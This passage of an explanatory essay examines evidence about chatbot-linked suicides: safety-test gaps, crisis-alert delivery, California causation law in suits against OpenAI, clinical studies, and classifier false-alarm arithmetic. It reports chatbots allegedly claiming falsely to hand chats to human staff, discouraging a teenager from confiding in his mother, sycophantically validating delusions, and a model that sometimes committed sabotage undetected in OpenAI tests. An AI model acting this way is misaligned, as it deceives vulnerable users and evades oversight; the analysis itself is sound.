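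OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens the following August. In October 2026, Common Sense Media concluded that it failed in five key areas and posed an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 98.7% for teenagers and self-harm because the two measure different things. OpenAI counts replies that break its policies, while Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter rules, judges whether a product is suitable for children. Its verdict matters because it tested the version with the teenage protections, which is the one OpenAI would want people to judge.

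### Testing a model without its app

Many researchers test models through an API, a connection for software developers, because it lets them run thousands of conversations automatically. These tests usually leave out the app's classifiers, age settings and parental alerts. OpenAI also runs its standard tests without these safeguards, to check how the model behaves by itself.

Testing a model through its API can make a product look worse than it is, because the app might have a classifier that blocks bad replies before users see them. It can also make the product look better than it is, because the app may add memory or a voice, which can worsen sycophancy or a user's attachment. An API result is therefore good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about what happened, or would happen, to a particular user. Transluce got special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study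 these differences, which few outsiders can do.

None of the scores above measures whether chatbots falsely claim to hand conversations over to human staff, as alleged in the Shamblin and Brooks cases, although testing for this would take little effort.

### Whether a flag reaches anyone

All of these tests evaluate what a chatbot writes. No company appears to have published a test of whether a flag about a suicidal user reaches a person in time to help.

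OpenAI has run that kind of test for other risks. The Astra card reports how well OpenAI's whole monitoring system detects dangerous requests about biology and hacking. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Sol could commit sabotage without triggering an alarm that summons the security team, and found that it sometimes could. OpenAI does not appear to have published equivalent results for its self-harm alerts.

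A company could create test accounts, have simulated users describe a crisis over several weeks, and record when the first flag appeared, when a reviewer opened the case and when a message reached the parent's or trusted contact's phone. Reviewers should not know which accounts are fake. OpenAI says it aims to review each trusted-contact case within an hour, so it could start by publishing how often it meets that target.

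Even a fast alert might not help. A parent could react angrily, or a friend could miss the message. To find out whether users fare better with one crisis message than another, OpenAI could randomly give them one of two that clinicians consider safe, then ask those who agree to a follow-up whether they contacted anyone and how they felt a week later. A modest trial could measure calls to a crisis line, though not suicides, which are too rare. Users' later chats would be a poor substitute for these answers, because someone who stops mentioning suicide may have recovered or may have learned that the subject sets off an alert.

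## What lawsuits can and cannot show about causes and frequency

Complaints tend to conflate whether a safeguard failed, whether the failure caused the harm, and how often such failures happen, although each question needs its own evidence. A chatbot can break its safety rules without hurting anyone, and a user can die by suicide even though every safeguard worked as intended.

The chat logs in Adam Raine's case can show whether ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother, but not whether he would have lived if it had urged him to talk to her. Logs from one account also can't show how many other teenagers got similar replies. Finding that out would require a sample of all users' conversations, which only OpenAI has.

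### What a jury has to decide

The coordinated ChatGPT suits are in California, though judges there may apply another state's law to a death elsewhere. California judges can give jurors a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), under which the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It does not have to be the only cause.

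This definition normally includes the older "but for" test, under which the defendant's conduct was not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for independent causes that were each enough to do the damage, such as two fires that reach a house together.

OpenAI argues that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. A jury could accept that and still find the company liable, because a second cause does not excuse a defendant whose own fault also contributed substantially to the harm.

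"Conduct" here means the faulty act or omission, not the existence of ChatGPT, so the jury also has to consider what would have happened if OpenAI had acted properly. If the fault was failing to alert Adam's parents, jurors must ask what the parents would have done after an alert. If the fault was rushed testing, they must ask whether more testing would have found the problem, whether OpenAI would have fixed it, and whether the fix would have changed what Adam did. The defence can dispute every step, and the testing claim has more of them, so causation is probably easier to prove for the missing alert.

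The plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose 100 teenagers would die without a parental alert and 70 of them would die even with one. The alert would save 30 lives, but a family with no other evidence could show only a 30% chance that it would have saved their child, so all 100 families would lose. If the alert would save 60, all 100 could win. A series of defence verdicts would therefore not prove that a missing safeguard was harmless.

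Evidence about the person can change those odds. Adam allegedly wrote that he wanted someone to find signs of his plans and stop him, which suggests an alert might have worked.

### Suicide as a break in the chain

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeals ruling, connected this rule to English common law, which made suicide a felony punishable by a shameful burial and seizure of the dead person's property. Suicide has never been a crime in California, so the court felt free to reconsider the rule.

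It held that someone who intends to cause serious distress can be liable for a suicide if that distress is a substantial factor in it, even if the suicide was unforeseeable. The Raines' lawyers may hope to use this exception, since *News Alert* describes their amended complaint as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". But deliberately keeping users engaged is different from intending to distress them, so the exception seems a poor fit.

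California's rule for negligence is narrower. As Crowley (2022), a trial judge, summarised it in a tentative ruling, a defendant can be liable if its negligence left the person unable to control suicidal impulses, but the law does not treat the negligence as the cause of a suicide if the person could still control them.

Jonathan Gavalas's father could fit his case to such a rule more easily than some other plaintiffs, because he alleges that Gemini drew his son into a delusion. The Raines' and the Shamblins' best evidence of ample warning is that their sons discussed their plans with ChatGPT at length, but OpenAI can use the same messages to argue that both sons were still in control of their actions.

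Courts in some other states consider whether the suicide was foreseeable, which is much better for plaintiffs. South Carolina has no general rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation, according to HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*. The jury there considers whether the suicide was foreseeable, unless the judge decides it was unforeseeable as a matter of law.

Nevada's Supreme Court adopted a similar approach in 2025. The law blog post *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025) presents the decision as covering all suicide cases, but the passage it quotes is about medical malpractice. A doctor owes patients a duty that a chatbot company may not owe its users.

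*Abolishing the Suicide Rule* (Long, 2019) found only a slight trend away from the traditional approach, and most courts were still reluctant to hold negligent defendants liable for suicides. Techdirt's *Human Problems* calls claims against AI companies over teenagers' suicides "a stretch" because so many overlapping factors shape a suicide. That is a reasonable reading of the older cases, but overlapping causes alone don't defeat a claim under the substantial-factor test, and Judge Conway let Megan Garcia's negligence claim go forward in Florida.

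### What researchers have found

A jury decides what happened to one person, while researchers are trying to find out whether chatbots make suicidal thoughts or delusions more likely in general. They don't yet have a firm answer. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" to describe a link without claiming causation, which nobody has established.

Some of the best clinical evidence comes from a Danish study of health records from nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, described in Aarhus University's *New research*. The researchers searched the notes for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their condition. Staff had not routinely asked about chatbots, so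 these numbers are not rates, and the notes can't show how the 38 would have fared without a chatbot.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group, The Human Line Project, had collected from affected users and people close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described suicides.

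Only 86 reports included a date, and in most of those the harm began between April and September 2025. That timing fits the theory that GPT-4o's sycophancy was to blame, since OpenAI released its most sycophantic update in April. But ChatGPT was also gaining users, and the group began collecting reports in August, when recent cases would have been freshest in people's minds. Morrin and colleagues rightly call their work "preliminary signal detection". As with reports of a drug's side effects, researchers can use these accounts to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how common the problem is.

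Surveys cover more people, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in their results. A survey of 20,847 people, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, found that daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Using AI may worsen depression, but depressed people may also turn to chatbots because they are lonely or can't find a therapist. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, so depression probably explains at least some of the link.

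The same review cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 13% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. This suggests that the lawsuits cover a tiny fraction of the harmful conversations. But the survey relies on the teenagers' own accounts, and without the chats nobody can tell what they counted as encouragement.

There is also evidence that chatbots help people. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* cites studies in which chatbots built for therapy improved common mental illnesses, though it warns that information on their safety is limited. Many people also use general chatbots for help with their mental health. Estimates in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* range from about 25% to 50% of those surveyed, some of whom were already chatbot users.

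In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, specialists accept that many of the benefits are real, but report that a minority of users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Both can be true, because a chatbot could slightly improve most users' moods while seriously harming a few, and an average would hide that harm.

AI companies could produce better evidence by choosing at random which users get a model update first. Researchers could then compare signs of crisis in users with and without the update. Any difference would probably come from the model rather than from the kind of person who uses it.

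### Why the number of lawsuits is a poor guide

A death leads to a lawsuit only if relatives suspect the chatbot, get into the account, find the conversations and persuade a lawyer to take an expensive case. Lawyers prefer cases with a serious loss, vivid chat logs and a defendant that can pay. Many families presumably never complete these steps, so lawsuits probably miss most harmful conversations. The conversations that appear in lawsuits are likely to be among the worst, so they are a poor sample of how chatbots usually respond.

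Most near misses also go unrecorded. The parents of Emma, the 13-year-old with the school Chromebook, sued after reaching her in time, but a teenager who gets a dangerous reply and feels better the next morning may never tell anyone. Lawsuits don't capture good outcomes either, such as when ChatGPT persuades a user to call a friend, because there is no harm to sue over.

Suppose a chatbot talks 1,000 people out of suicide in a year and pushes 50 towards it. Courts might see ten of those 50 cases and none of the 1,000. They would see the same ten cases if the chatbot had never helped anybody.

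The 1,000 successes would not excuse the company's negligence in the other cases, just as saving hundreds of patients would not excuse a surgeon's negligence with the next one. But the successes matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether chatbots should discuss suicide at all.

Some events, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooting, produce many filings. News stories are no better as a sample. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* warns that reports of users' dependence on chatbots often rest on what journalists or relatives believed, not on clinical measures.

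Researchers also know little about how many people turn to chatbots when they are suicidal. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the rate at which people intend to do so as unknown, and the study had only 58 participants.

Lawsuits are better at showing that a particular failure can happen, and sometimes that it recurs. In both the Shamblin and Brooks cases, for example, ChatGPT allegedly made false claims about human involvement. Discovery could also reveal how often OpenAI's tests and logs recorded the same failure.

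### Altman's estimate of 1,500 a week

The best-known figure for how often ChatGPT users die by suicide comes from Sam Altman's interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025, two weeks after the Raines sued. Altman said that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, which would mean 1,500 users a week. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, he added "assuming this is right" and said of these users, "They probably talked about it."

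Altman's starting figure is about right. Fortune (2025) cites the World Health Organization's estimate of 720,000 suicides a year, or nearly 14,000 a week. But his calculation only gives the number of users who would die by suicide if they had the same suicide rate as everyone else. The result would be the same whether ChatGPT prevented suicides, caused them or had no effect. ChatGPT's users also differ from the world population in age and nationality, both of which affect suicide rates.

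We can only guess whether these people discussed suicide with ChatGPT. Some may have used it only for recipes or work emails. *News Alert* presents such conversations as something Altman admitted, stating that he estimates 1,500 people a week "were talking to ChatGPT about suicide" before they died. He inferred the number from general statistics and did not cite any chat logs.

The interview took place five months after Adam died, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was alive. It still helps the plaintiffs a little on foreseeability, because OpenAI's chief executive expected some users to be suicidal, as anyone running a service with hundreds of millions of users should.

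### False alarms among 800 million users

Working out which users are in danger is much harder. The Daily Aus reported that OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% for suicide and self-harm amounted to about 1.2 million people a week, out of more than 800 million users.

A classifier that caught 90% of those 1.2 million and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would correctly flag 1.08 million people and wrongly flag almost 8 million. Only 12% of the roughly 9.1 million people flagged would be at risk, because there are more than 600 users who are not at risk for each one who is.

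At five minutes per person, reviewing everyone flagged would take about 756,000 hours a week, or roughly 19,000 full-time staff. OpenAI could reduce the work by raising the cut-off for a flag. It could also have the classifier check each account twice a week, using different conversations, and send reviewers only the accounts it flagged both times. The error rates below are invented.

| Rule for sending an account to a reviewer | At-risk users flagged | Other users flagged | Share at risk | Staff needed |
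|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% | 18,900 |
| Higher cut-off (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 720,000 | 799,000 | 47% | 3,200 |
| Two flags, if errors are independent | 972,000 | 80,000 | 92% | 2,200 |
| Two flags, if half the false alarms recur | 972,000 | 3,994,000 | 20% | 10,300 |

The higher cut-off reduces the work by more than 80%, but the classifier would miss 480,000 people at risk instead of 120,000. Requiring two flags looks far better if the errors are independent, but they probably aren't, because a novelist whose murder scenes or suicide notes trigger the classifier once may well trigger it again. Waiting for a second flag also delays help for people who need it immediately.

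Even a correct flag does not mean that the person will die. If all 1,500 people in Altman's estimate were among the 1.2 million, about one in 800 of that group would die in a given week.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested a classifier for Sona, a mental health chatbot. On conversations that clinicians had rated, it caught all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 that showed no sign of a crisis. At that rate, 800 million users would produce about 5 million false alarms a week. Because the test was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 million to 18 million. The test also left out borderline conversations, which would probably cause more errors.

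Reaching people was harder than detecting them. In the second phase of the trial, 172 of 650 adults triggered an alert, mostly through a questionnaire. Clinicians first tried to contact them after an average of about 12 minutes but reached only 42%, even though the app had told participants to expect a call. In one of the 71 completed risk assessments, the participant was having suicidal thoughts at the time. Clinicians had tried and failed to reach that participant after an alert about a month earlier.

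### What a company "knew"

A single classifier flag is weak evidence that OpenAI knew a user was suicidal, because at the original cut-off in the example, almost nine in ten flagged users would not be at risk.

Adam Raine's account allegedly produced more than twenty flags a week by the end. A reviewer would learn little more from twenty flags on the same short story than from one, but a series of messages about separate suicide attempts, like those Raine described, would be strong evidence of danger. A reviewer could usually tell the difference by reading a few of the messages.

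OpenAI would have needed far fewer than 19,000 reviewers to find an account like Adam's. At five minutes per account, 1,000 reviewers could check 480,000 accounts a week, about 5% of those flagged in the example. If the company had ranked accounts by how alarming they were, Adam's would probably have been near the top. OpenAI can reasonably say that it could not read every flagged conversation, but that would not explain a failure to read the worst ones.

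What counts as knowledge also depends on the legal claim. OpenAI's staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's account before they banned her, so the company actually knew what she had written. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) discusses her case in arguing that a duty to protect or warn would make AI companies' liability clearer. A flag that nobody opened is much weaker evidence of actual knowledge. In a negligence claim, though, the Raines can argue that OpenAI should have known, because a careful company would have had a person review an account like their son's.

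That argument could still hold even if the family's lawyers produced the flags after Adam died, but the family would then have to show that OpenAI should have been looking for such messages.
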